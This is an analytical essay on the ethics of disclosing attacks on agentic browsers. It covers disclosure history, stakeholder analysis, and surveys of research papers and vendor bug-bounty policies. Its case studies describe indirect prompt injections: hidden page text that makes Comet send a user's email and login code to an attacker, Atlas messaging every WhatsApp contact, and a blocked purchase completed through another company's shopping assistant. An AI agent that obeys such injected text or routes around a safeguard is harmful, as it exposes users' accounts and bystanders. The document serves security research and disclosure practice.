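# The ethics of publishing attacks on deployed AI agents

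## Attacks on AI agents and the ways of publishing them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools on a user's behalf. Several companies now build agents into web browsers, and security researchers keep finding ways for outsiders to take control of them. Anyone who finds such an attack has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing it, and how much detail to include. Software security has customs for these decisions, but they developed around flaws that a vendor could fix with an update, and it is unclear how well they suit attacks on agents.

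### What an agentic browser does

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in AI agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an ordinary browser window with the agent in a side panel. The user types a goal, and the agent plans a series of steps, clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between pages. The agent keeps an interaction history of the user's instructions, what it observed on each page and its own replies, so material from one page remains available when the agent moves to the next.

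Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser of this kind. Anthropic offers an extension for Google's Chrome, and Google has put Gemini in Chrome's sidebar. OpenAI launched a browser called Atlas in October 2025 and abandoned it in August 2026. According to Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026), ChatGPT can now fill in forms and send messages in a user's open Chrome tabs, with approval for each site.

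These agents act with the user's logged-in accounts because they work inside the user's browser. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, usually a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests. The agent's requests carry the same token, so a bank or mail service cannot easily tell the agent's clicks from the user's. The vendors want this access so that the agent can do tasks such as finding a receipt in the user's mailbox. In the newsletter article *Open Sesame!*, aicentral (2026) points out that Comet, Anthropic's extension and OpenAI's Codex extension share this design, although they serve quite different customers.

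Ordinary browsers limit what a hostile page can do with those accounts through the same-origin policy. Under this policy, a script on one page may read another page's data only if both addresses have the same scheme (http or https), host name and port number, which together make up the origin. An agent can move data between origins without any script breaking this rule, for example by reading a bank page, keeping the balance in its history and later typing it into a form on another site. Wang and colleagues found such transfers in existing agentic browsers even when no attacker was present.

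In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven agentic browsers and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a complete data theft only on Atlas. For Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's extension, they showed the weaker result that the theft would be possible if an injection succeeded.

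### How indirect prompt injection works

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces the concept to Greshake and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues, and stresses that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

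The weakness lies in how a language model receives its input. The vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page all arrive in one stretch of text. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* locates the root cause there: nothing reliably marks which words carry authority and which are only material to work on. Since developers train models to follow instructions, a model may obey an order that it finds in the material. (Researchers dispute whether anyone can fully repair this in models built as they are now.)

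The attacker may own the page or may only have posted on it. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate cases because an owner controls the whole page, while someone who posts on it controls only part. The second case is arguably harder for users to guard against, since avoiding disreputable websites does not protect them from a malicious comment on a reputable one.

Four parties may each contribute to such a flaw. The vendor of the agentic browser decides which page content goes to the model and which actions need the user's confirmation. The model provider supplies the language model that follows page content as if it were a command. The website operator may host the attacker's text or provide the account that the agent opens. The user chose the product, logged in and asked for the task. OpenAI was both vendor and provider for Atlas, whereas Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Firefox with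 Anthropic's Claude as the agent.

It can be hard to assign fault for an attack on an agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported in August 2026 on a demonstration by the security firm Zenity, in which a hidden instruction on a web page made OpenAI's Atlas message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account, although WhatsApp itself had no flaw. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed it. OpenAI could stop Atlas from passing on such requests, or Amazon could make its assistant check with the customer, but neither company can make the other's change.

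### Payload, class and taxonomy

A payload is the specific text or file that carries out one attack. An attack class is a group of attacks that work the same way, whatever their wording or target. A threat taxonomy is a scheme that sorts attacks into named classes by stated rules.

An attack in *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why publishing a payload differs from publishing a class of attack. Someone posts an invented safety hazard as an ordinary customer review, and an agent that reads it rejects the honest businesses and recommends the attacker's. The payload is the exact text of one such review. Publishing it gives attackers something to copy and vendors something to test with, though it may stop working when the model or the filter changes. The class is the general finding that an agent's caution can steer it wrongly even when the text contains no command.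 If only the class is published, attackers learn what kind of review to write but do not get a finished one, and defenders learn that a filter built to recognise commands will probably miss it.

A taxonomy of attacks shows how they are related, and therefore which of them a single defence might cover. How much new information it contains depends partly on its rules for inclusion. PIAtlas, the taxonomy in *SoK* (2026), adds a new class of prompt injection only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the attack appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. A taxonomy with this rule mostly reorganises information that attackers could already have read.

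Researchers can publish some of these layers and withhold others. Zendel and colleagues notified model providers, browser-agent vendors and the makers of injection detectors, set a ninety-day delay, and described the class of attack but withheld the full set of payloads. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes four classes of violation and demonstrates working exploits, but does not name the products because the affected vendors had declined to coordinate.

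### Private reporting, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

Private reporting means telling only those who can fix a flaw. If no publication follows, the public never learns of it. Coordinated disclosure adds publication after an agreed or announced delay, called an embargo, which is often 90 days. Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, including a working demonstration, with little or no warning to the vendor.

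CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has mediated between researchers and vendors for decades, makes finer distinctions between types of disclosure. In its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, coordinated disclosure requires the researcher and vendor to negotiate a date and publish jointly. A researcher who announces a date without negotiating it practises what the industry calls "responsible disclosure", a term CERT/CC considers too vague. CERT/CC also describes limited disclosure, a middle option between silence and full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes some information but withholds technical details to slow attackers down. Brave's report on Mozilla's Tabstack, a web-browsing service for AI agents, came close to coordinated disclosure. Brave reported an injection flaw on 13 May 2026, Mozilla confirmed it the next day, and by 1 June Mozilla had a fix, which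 Brave checked itself. Brave then showed Mozilla the relevant passages before publishing.

The present compromise followed a long dispute. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* starts in 1853, with a locksmith's treatise that defended open discussion of weak locks, and moves on to Zardoz, a closed mailing list of 1989 whose members argued over how much detail to share even among themselves. Vendors often ignored private reports, and an early article from USENIX, the computing association, describes researchers turning to full disclosure to make them act. Others thought full disclosure did more harm than good. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported that in July 2000 the security expert Marcus Ranum said it was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning attackers who run other people's tools. Compromises appeared the same year. A widely circulated policy by a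 researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy gave vendors five working days to answer a report, though not to fix the flaw, and CERT/CC (2000) adopted its own disclosure policy. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky worked in secret with many vendors so that they could repair a flaw in the internet's naming system on the same day, but details leaked soon afterwards. Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated" in 2010, and an international standard in 2014 told vendors how to receive reports. CERT/CC defends the compromise by arguing that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication serves society best. The arrangement works well when a fix exists by the end of the embargo and reaches users quickly, which automatic updates have made much easier.

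### Brave's reports on Comet and Fellou

In 2025 the browser maker Brave was building its own browsing agent and looked at competitors' products for comparison. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found that when a user asked one of them, Comet, to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a summary and hidden text in a Reddit comment caused Comet to collect the user's email address from a Perplexity account page and a one-time login code from the user's open Gmail, and to send both to the attacker. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account.

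Brave discovered the flaw on 25 July 2025 and reported it to Perplexity the same day. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix on 27 July. Brave retested on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent further details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. A final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its report. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again and added a note to the post.

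Perplexity already knew that instructions on web pages could make Comet leak a user's data. Trail of Bits, which it had hired to attack Comet before launch, had obtained a user's Gmail contents that way. Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), only in February 2026. In it, Perplexity's security lead credits the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". That same month, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, recorded no documented third-party testing for Comet. Brave's August 2025 post was therefore only partly new to Perplexity, which had missed this route, but largely new to Comet's users, who had no audit to read.

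The follow-up, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported on 21 October 2025 that Comet also followed instructions in nearly invisible text in screenshots that users took of web pages. Brave had told Perplexity on 1 October and given notice of publication the next day. The same post covered Fellou, another agentic browser, which sent a page's contents to its model even when the user only asked it to visit the page, so visible text on the page could override the user's request. Brave had reported that flaw on 20 August, 62 days before publication. The timelines for the two flaws list no reply or fix. Willison (2025), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, wrote the same day that he could not tell from the post whether either vendor had dealt with the problem.

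At Opera's request, Brave held back one further finding, which concerned Opera Neon, a browser then in early access. According to Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Brave reported the flaw on 14 October, and Opera closed the report three days later as "Not Applicable". On 20 October Opera said it had dismissed the report by accident and asked for time, and it fixed the flaw a day later. Opera's own account describes quick validation, a low risk and a same-day repair, which fits Brave's dates only if the time is counted from when Opera reopened the report.

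By then Brave was calling the problem systemic across AI browsers. Later findings support that view. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reported that Zenity had found further injection flaws in Comet that could expose local files and stored passwords. This time Perplexity had addressed the underlying fault before publication. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's personal website, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Sahib has an interest in crediting Brave's posts with this effect, although they were partly meant to put public pressure on vendors.

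### The decisions in the case

A researcher in Chaikin's position meets the following decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Is the behaviour a flaw worth reporting? Opera's first answer to Brave was no.
2. Who should hear about it? Brave's timeline for the first Comet flaw mentions only Perplexity. The demonstration also ran through Reddit and Gmail, and a model provider may have had a part to fix as well.
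3. What should happen when a fix fails its retest? On 28 July Brave sent more details and went on waiting. It could instead have warned users at once, without explaining the attack.
4. When does the waiting end? Brave gave notice on 11 August, before it had confirmed a working fix, and published well inside the customary 90 days. Fellou got more than twice as long as Perplexity, apparently to no effect.
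5. How much should the post contain? Brave named the product, set out the stages of the attack and showed it working. A description of the class would have told users less about their own risk and attackers less about Comet.
6. Is this one product's bug or a whole class? The August post centred on Comet, while the October post made a claim about every AI browser, including those whose makers had received no report.
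7. What if the fix turns out to be incomplete after publication? Brave could report the flaw again, but the description was already public, and the note it added told every reader that this kind of attack still worked.

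## Who is affected, and how researchers weigh harm against benefit

A stakeholder analysis can make decisions like those in the Brave case less haphazard. The researcher lists everyone a study may affect, sets out the harms and benefits to each, and explains the decision. Some academic conferences have required this analysis in submitted papers. A company that publishes on its own blog, as Brave does, isn't bound by that requirement but could still do the analysis.

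### The steps of a stakeholder analysis

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper submitted to the association's 2026 security conference to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, but authors could use another method if they justified it.

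The analysis starts with a list of affected parties, which USENIX wants to include everyone, from companies and society at large to the research team itself. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates direct from indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders take part in the research or interact with it, such as study participants and maintainers of the tested software. Indirect stakeholders have no contact with the research but may be affected by it. The guide names five direct types and eight indirect ones, including end users, vulnerable groups, other researchers, public institutions and adversaries.

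The same party can fall into different groups in different cases. Davis and colleagues normally count adversaries as indirect, but they list them as direct in a worked example about a tool that finds flaws in the networking software of small devices, presumably because attackers could use the tool to look for flaws in other products. The same reasoning would apply when a researcher releases working attack code against an agentic browser.

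The authors then describe how the research procedures affect each party and, separately, how publication does. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues found the same division when they interviewed security researchers about the purpose of ethics rules (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*). The division is useful because the two kinds of effect call for different remedies. A researcher controls a test and can stop it, but nobody can withdraw a published attack, and its effects depend on what other people do with it.

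USENIX also distinguishes tangible harms, such as lost money, from violations of rights that may leave no tangible damage. A test that makes an agent open a stranger's mailbox violates the stranger's privacy even if the researcher deletes the messages unread.

Authors must next report which harms they reduced, how they did so, and which harms remain. Finally, they explain their decisions to do the research and to publish it. It can be reasonable to do the research but not publish it, and USENIX tells authors and reviewers to accept that leaving finished work unpublished is sometimes the most ethical course. It also warns authors against making a decision first and looking for an argument afterwards, and against copying the reasoning of earlier papers.

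Davis and colleagues recommend identifying stakeholders at least twice, first while planning the project and again when its methods are settled. Researchers who attack a deployed agent probably need to do so again after the vendor replies. When Brave's retest on 28 July showed that Perplexity's fix was incomplete, the likely effects of publishing changed for nearly every stakeholder.

### The four principles of the Menlo Report

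USENIX suggests that authors consider each stakeholder under four principles from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The Menlo Report adapts the principles of an older report on biomedical research to computing, where a study can reach far more people, much faster, and can harm people who never took part.

The principle of respect for persons requires informed consent and protection for vulnerable people. A researcher who attacks an agent through accounts created for the test has little difficulty meeting these requirements, but one who plants hidden instructions on a busy public forum may hijack the agents of people who have not consented.

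Beneficence requires researchers to keep data confidential and to balance risks against benefits. Most of the argument about publishing attacks concerns this principle.

Justice concerns the fair distribution of burdens and benefits. A technical post about an attack on a browser agent mainly helps readers who follow security news and know how to change their settings, but the risk that someone will copy the attack falls on all users, including those who will never hear of the post.

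The principle of respect for law and public interest covers legal compliance, and auditors of ethics sections have also used it to cover vulnerability disclosure. Testing a commercial agent may breach the vendor's terms of service. USENIX does not forbid this, but it expects authors to have assessed the risk and judged the breach appropriate in their circumstances.

The report has influenced practice less than its reputation suggests. Hantke and colleagues examined the calls for papers of four leading security conferences and found that none mentioned it until 2022, ten years after publication. Their interviewees found it hard to act on and too tied to the problems of its time. The Department has since archived the report without naming a replacement, as Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

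### A worked example for a browser agent

The table below applies these steps to an imagined case similar to Brave's. A researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes an agentic browser send the user's private mail to an outsider, and plans to publish the finding after giving the vendor some time.

| Party | Effects of the test | Effects of publication | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
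| Users of the browser | None if the researcher uses test accounts; loss of privacy if real users open the test page | Some can protect themselves; others may suffer copied attacks | Keep the test page private; give plain advice on safer use |
| Browser vendor | Cost of test traffic and of examining the report | Pressure to repair quickly; lost customers | Report privately; give notice of publication; mention any fix |
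| Model provider | Test traffic, perhaps against its terms | Evidence for improving the model; possible blame for the vendor's design | Send it the report too; explain which component failed |
| Website operators | Hostile text on their pages; automated requests | Copied text from attackers; unfair suspicion of the site | Test on a replica; say that the site itself had no flaw |
| Customers' security teams | None | A reason to restrict the browser; urgent work if no fix exists | Describe settings that reduce the risk |
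| Bystanders | Exposure if their messages are in a tested account | Harm if a hijacked agent leaks their mail or writes to them | Fill test accounts with invented correspondence |
| The researchers | Legal risk; suspended accounts | Credit or new business; legal threats; damage to their name if they are wrong | Take legal advice; declare interests; correct errors |

Security teams at companies that use the browser can block it or keep it away from sensitive accounts before a fix exists, but they won't know to do so if researchers report the attack only to the vendor. Publication therefore helps these teams most when the vendor is slow to release a fix, which is also when it is most dangerous to users without a security team.

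Attacks can affect bystanders who did not choose to use the product. In Zenity's demonstration against Atlas, the agent sent a message to every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. Those contacts did not need to use an agentic browser to receive it, and they could not have prevented it by changing their own settings.

The table has no row for attackers because their gain should not count in favour of publishing. Their gain matters because of the harm it causes users and bystanders, and the size of that harm depends on whether attackers learn something new.

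The table does not weight its entries, and researchers rarely know how many users will read a warning or how many attackers will copy a technique. It does show the main difficulty, which is that the largest benefit and the largest harm of publication both affect users. The researcher is mostly weighing the interests of users who would act on a warning against those of users who would become victims.

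### When consequences and rights disagree

In its 2025 ethics guidelines, USENIX connected two of the Menlo principles with two traditions in moral philosophy. Beneficence leads towards consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by the balance of good and harm it produces. Respect for persons leads towards deontological ethics, which asks whether the act honours duties and rights. A researcher can be more confident in an answer if both traditions lead to it. When they differ, USENIX wants authors to explain which they followed and why.

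*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), by Tadayoshi Kohno, Yasemin Acar and Wulf Loh, explores such disagreements. A trolley problem is an artificial dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person rather than five. The paper presents similar dilemmas about security research and analyses them by consequences and by rights, without claiming that either approach is correct. One concerns a flaw that nobody can repair in an implanted medical device. If an attack is unlikely and the news would frighten patients away from a device that helps them, weighing consequences favours silence, but the patients' right to make informed decisions about their own bodies favours telling them.

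An agentic browser whose fix failed raises a similar question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a full account of the attack would let 200 users avoid it but lead attackers to 300 others who would otherwise have been safe. Publication would then leave 100 more victims than silence, so a researcher who only counts victims would not publish. On a rights view, the 200 users are entitled to know that a product with access to their mail is unsafe, and the researcher may not keep them ignorant to protect others.

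But the 300 can also claim a right not to be endangered by the researcher for the sake of warning someone else. A defender of publication would reply that the thieves wrong them and the researcher does not, but this is persuasive only to the extent that the researcher could not foresee the thefts. In practice, the researcher can usually compromise by telling users that the agent is unsafe with logged-in accounts while withholding the method. This meets much of the first group's claim and puts the 300 at less risk than full publication would.

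The conflict can also arise during the research, before anyone decides whether to publish. In a case that security researchers still argue about, a team at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice, without first getting their consent. Someone who considers only consequences could defend the experiment if it did little damage and exposed a serious weakness, but the lack of consent is a strong objection for anyone who starts from respect for persons, whatever the experiment revealed.

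The university's ethics board decided that the work did not involve human subjects. A leading conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the authors withdrew it after an outcry. Sri Ramulu and colleagues take the case as a sign that a board's approval may not be enough for security research. The case is also a warning to anyone who wants to test a browser agent, because the most realistic test involves real users who do not know about it.

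### Which losses to a vendor count

USENIX explicitly counts companies among the stakeholders, and Davis and colleagues include the reputation of private organisations among the things research may affect. That does not mean every loss to a vendor weighs equally against publication.

The burden that a test places on a live service counts as a harm, and researchers both cause it and can reduce it. USENIX asks researchers who probe live services to consider processor time, staff effort and damage to the system's state, and to scale their experiments down.

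A vendor that sells an unsafe agent owes its customers a repair no matter who finds the flaw, so a researcher who publishes the flaw is responsible at most for the additional burden of a rushed repair. For example, a week's notice might force engineers to release a crude filter when another month would have allowed a better design. This is a reason to give vendors reasonable notice, but a fairly weak reason not to publish at all.

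Copycat attacks hurt users first, for example by stealing their mail or money. A researcher who lists that loss under users and again under the vendor counts it twice, so the vendor's entry should include only its additional losses, such as support costs or compensation.

Damage to a company's reputation is the hardest harm to weigh. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied companies' questionable marketing claims. The researcher believed the findings were true but would damage the companies, could not decide whether publishing them was ethical, and chose not to. This seems too cautious as a general rule, because a company isn't entitled to business that depends on customers being misinformed about its product's safety. If a fair report leads people to stop using an agent that leaks their email, that is part of the benefit of publishing it.

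A strict consequentialist would be right to count a company's loss as harm even when the company deserves it, since employees and investors suffer too. But the same calculation has to include the customers who escape harm, the safer competitors who gain business, and the stronger reason every vendor then has to test its product. These benefits will often outweigh the loss.

Vendors can also suffer undeserved losses if a report exaggerates the danger or leaves out a fix. A report may also name only one product when its rivals have the same weakness, leading users to switch to something equally unsafe. Brave's first post, which centred on Comet, carried this risk. Researchers should try to avoid undeserved losses by writing accurately and testing more than one product.

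In a 2007 study, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal estimated the size of these losses from the share prices of software vendors after 147 announcements of flaws in their products. Using the event-study method, they estimated how each share would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole market, and attributed the difference to the announcement. On average a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value. The loss was greater when the flaw was severe, when the vendor was small or faced strong competition, and when no patch was ready.

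The result for missing patches suggests that publication gives vendors an incentive to prepare a patch in time. A researcher who tried to spare vendors every loss of reputation would weaken that incentive. However, a share price combines expected repair costs, lost sales and damaged trust, so the study cannot show how much of a loss was deserved. Its data also come from an older software market. The method does not work for companies without traded shares, such as Perplexity when Brave reported on Comet.

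### Researchers with something to sell

Brave was building its own browsing agent when it examined Comet, and users who left Comet might have switched to Brave's browser. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and LayerX, another security company that publishes attacks on agentic browsers, sells protection for browsers. All three companies gain when the public takes these attacks seriously.

Such an interest gives little reason to doubt that a flaw exists, because the vendor can repeat the demonstration and see whether it works. In Comet's case, Trail of Bits had found the same kind of weakness while working for Perplexity itself.

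A company's interests can more easily affect its judgements about an attack than its claim that the attack succeeded, so readers should be more cautious about those judgements. They include which competitor to examine, whether to publish in the week of a product launch, how severe to call the flaw and whether to describe it as typical of a whole industry. Brave delayed a post about Opera, another rival, when Opera asked for time, which counts somewhat in Brave's favour.

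Academics have interests too, since their careers depend on publications. Conferences favour new and striking results, which may tempt an author to present a minor variation as a new class of attack. An industry researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues saw ethics largely as a way to deal with conflicting interests among those who do the work, those who pay for it and those it affects.

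USENIX requires accepted papers to name all sources of funding and tells authors to disclose affiliations or interests that could matter to a reader. A company blog could meet the same standard in a sentence. Disclosure gives readers reason to be careful, but they would learn more if a browser maker tested its own agent by the same method and published the result next to its rival's, or gave an independent tester access to both. Readers could then check whether the company had singled out its competitor.

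### What security papers say about ethics

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined how researchers handled these questions in all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839. Many of those papers offered proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability or study people, so the omission was not always a failing. The other 315 discussed ethics, 270 of them in a dedicated section.

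Disclosure came up most often. The team counted 257 papers that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, while 159, about one in seven, weighed risks against benefits or reduced the risks. Only 18 dealt with fairness, and 36 referred to the Menlo Report by name. Many authors apparently treat a private report to the vendor as the main ethical duty. For an attack on an agent, that report addresses only one or two rows of the table above.

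The written sections may understate how much thought went into the work. The team also interviewed 24 researchers, who described long discussions with colleagues and said they had dropped some ideas on ethical grounds before starting. Such abandoned ideas don't appear in published papers. Because the interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues. They commonly relied on instinct and experience, and few had received formal training.

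Several had trouble even with the first step of the analysis. One said that researchers sometimes do not know which software library contains a flaw, and can struggle to find the right person's email address. With agents, an outsider may also be unable to tell which company's model a browser is running.

### Papers that build attacking agents

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) is a narrower audit of research with a more obvious potential for misuse. Its 2026 revision examines 54 papers presenting AI agents built to break into computer systems. The agents are meant to automate penetration testing, in which security professionals break into systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. They are dual use, because anyone who obtains one can direct it at a victim who has given no permission.

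Happe and Cito took 35 papers from a database search and 19 from works that cite two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six conferences. Happe scored the papers first, two language models scored them again as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

They found that 31 papers, or 57 per cent, acknowledged that others could misuse the work. Only eight, or 15 per cent, reported a concrete mitigation, which meant disclosing a flaw or bypass, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Four papers, or 7 per cent, explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead. By contrast, 91 per cent described measures to contain the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated system. Those measures protect the laboratory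 and its surroundings during the test, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

Twenty-one papers released their code, and another six printed the offensive prompts without the full code. Four withheld the code or restricted access to it, citing security. The other 23 did not mention availability. Papers that released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than the rest (70 per cent compared with 44 per cent), possibly because authors who release a tool feel obliged to address misuse, while those who release nothing see less need.

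The gap between 57 and 15 per cent depends partly on a strict definition of a countermeasure. If general advice to defenders, such as hardening a network, also counts, 33 per cent of the papers offered one. Happe and Cito also tried a very generous calculation, counting every unreleased prototype as a precaution and every laboratory safeguard as a sign that the authors had recognised the danger. On that basis 96 per cent recognised it and 70 per cent acted on it, a much smaller gap. Both calculations cover only what authors reported, and some may have taken other precautions.

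These papers describe agents built to attack other systems, whereas researchers such as Brave's attack an agent that the public already uses. An obvious mitigation for someone who attacks Comet is to tell Perplexity, and that alone would count as concrete under Happe and Cito's definition. Most of the 54 papers had nothing new to report, because their agents applied known techniques to test systems. Only one found new vulnerabilities, and its researchers reported them. The 15 per cent figure is therefore probably too low for research on agentic browsers.

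The two kinds of research overlap when a paper describes a way around a commercial language model's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Nine papers did this. A guardrail that fails is a weakness in a deployed product, and the provider may be able to fix it. None of the nine papers mentioned telling the provider, although three papers in the collection recorded contact with a provider about dangerous capabilities. Happe and Cito think researchers now see a bypass as a by-product of getting their agent to work and no longer as a finding in its own right.

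### What conference rules can change

Conference organisers have tried to improve ethical practice through rules. Hantke and colleagues traced this effort using 99 calls for papers and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. Debates in the 2000s about infiltrating botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, led to workshops and then to the Menlo Report. USENIX first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call for papers, in a single sentence. From 2022, after the Linux affair, conferences began to set up research ethics committees. When reviewers flag a paper, the committee questions its authors and makes a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide.

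Review at that stage comes late, because the experiment is over and the authors may have already published a preprint. A committee can keep a paper out of the proceedings, but it cannot undo harm from the test or recall an attack that is already online. This is a good reason to do the analysis before the research begins, though a rule about submitted papers can encourage that but hardly enforce it.

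USENIX made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference. The change surprised many authors, and in the first round the organisers rejected more than 20 per cent of papers, mainly because the section was missing. Several of Hantke's interviewees feared that heavier regulation would lead to mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section. The study proposes shared policies and teaching material across conferences. One of its authors, Ben Stock, co-chaired the 2026 USENIX conference, so he was also evaluating rules he helped to administer.

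Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules would close the gap they found, because an author can satisfy most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and possible harms without preventing any harm. Their own checklist therefore also asks authors to give advice to defenders, report guardrail bypasses to model providers, and consider how better models could change the balance between harm and benefit. An agent that is harmless today may become dangerous when someone connects it to a stronger model, a possibility that only two of the 54 papers mentioned.

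USENIX has since relaxed its rule. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 conference and has applied to submissions since August 2026, says the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory", though still strongly encouraged. Reviewers will continue to assess ethics, may ask authors for more information, and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need only limited analysis and wants serious effort reserved for new or substantial risks. It is unclear which description fits another prompt injection against another agentic browser, because the technique is familiar but each new product exposes different accounts and puts a different group of users at risk.

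## Which flaws AI companies accept reports about

A researcher who reports an attack privately depends on the company to treat it as a flaw. Opera, for example, at first dismissed a report from Brave. Companies list in their reporting policies which kinds of flaw are in scope, meaning they accept reports about them, and those with a bug bounty also pay for valid reports. Companies mostly agree on whether familiar security failures are in scope but disagree about flaws in how a model behaves.

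### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from lists of products in nine categories, published by the market research firm Gartner. For each company, they searched the standard files where websites list security contacts, three bug bounty platforms and the wider web, then checked the company's own site.

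They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36 per cent), not even an email address. Forty per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 21 companies gave little more than a contact.

The team divided the 168 policies they found into standard elements such as scope, rewards and legal protection. AI flaws were mentioned by 48 companies, or 18 per cent of the sample, and the team extracted 422 passages from their policies. Two authors independently coded 100 of these passages, with a kappa of 0.816 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1), and the first author then coded the rest. The team also found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025 in archived versions of the policies.

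The table shows how often companies placed some of the main kinds of flaw in or out of scope. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, and model extraction means reconstructing a company's private model, for example from the model's answers.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
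| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 cases, or 71 per cent, and one company changing its policy would move that figure by seven points. One such change on jailbreaking would raise its rate from 27 to 36 per cent. Companies that mention AI also tend to have fuller policies in general, so these rates are weak evidence about the other 216.

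The difference between the rows is more reliable than any single rate. When companies described a flaw by the security goal it violates, such as control over data or the integrity of a system, they accepted it in 29 of 32 cases. Brave's attack on Comet can be described by its method, prompt injection, or by its result, unauthorised access to data. A researcher reporting a similar finding would probably do better to open with the result.

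### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. One profile, proactive, covered the 46 companies that gave some guidance on AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla, encouraged reports of AI flaws and explained what qualified. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, added AI products or types of attack to an ordinary policy without much explanation. The remaining eight directed AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel, such as a web form.

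OpenAI and Brave were both among those eight in 2025. While Brave was publishing attacks on its rivals' agents, its own policy excluded "issues with models" from valid vulnerabilities. Researchers could not be sure whether that exclusion covered a hijacked agent.

The 115 companies that had a reporting channel but no guidance on AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI. Others in this group use platforms such as HackerOne, whose submission forms now include AI categories, so a researcher can file a report but may not know whether the company will consider it.

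The label "restrictive" is a little misleading for the last 103 companies. Only seven of them refused AI reports outright, and at least one of those, Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young companies without a security process yet.

### Comparison with incidents and research

The study also compared the policies with reported harm and academic work. It took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. The academic work consisted of 260 articles on AI attacks from four security conferences held between 2020 and 2024.

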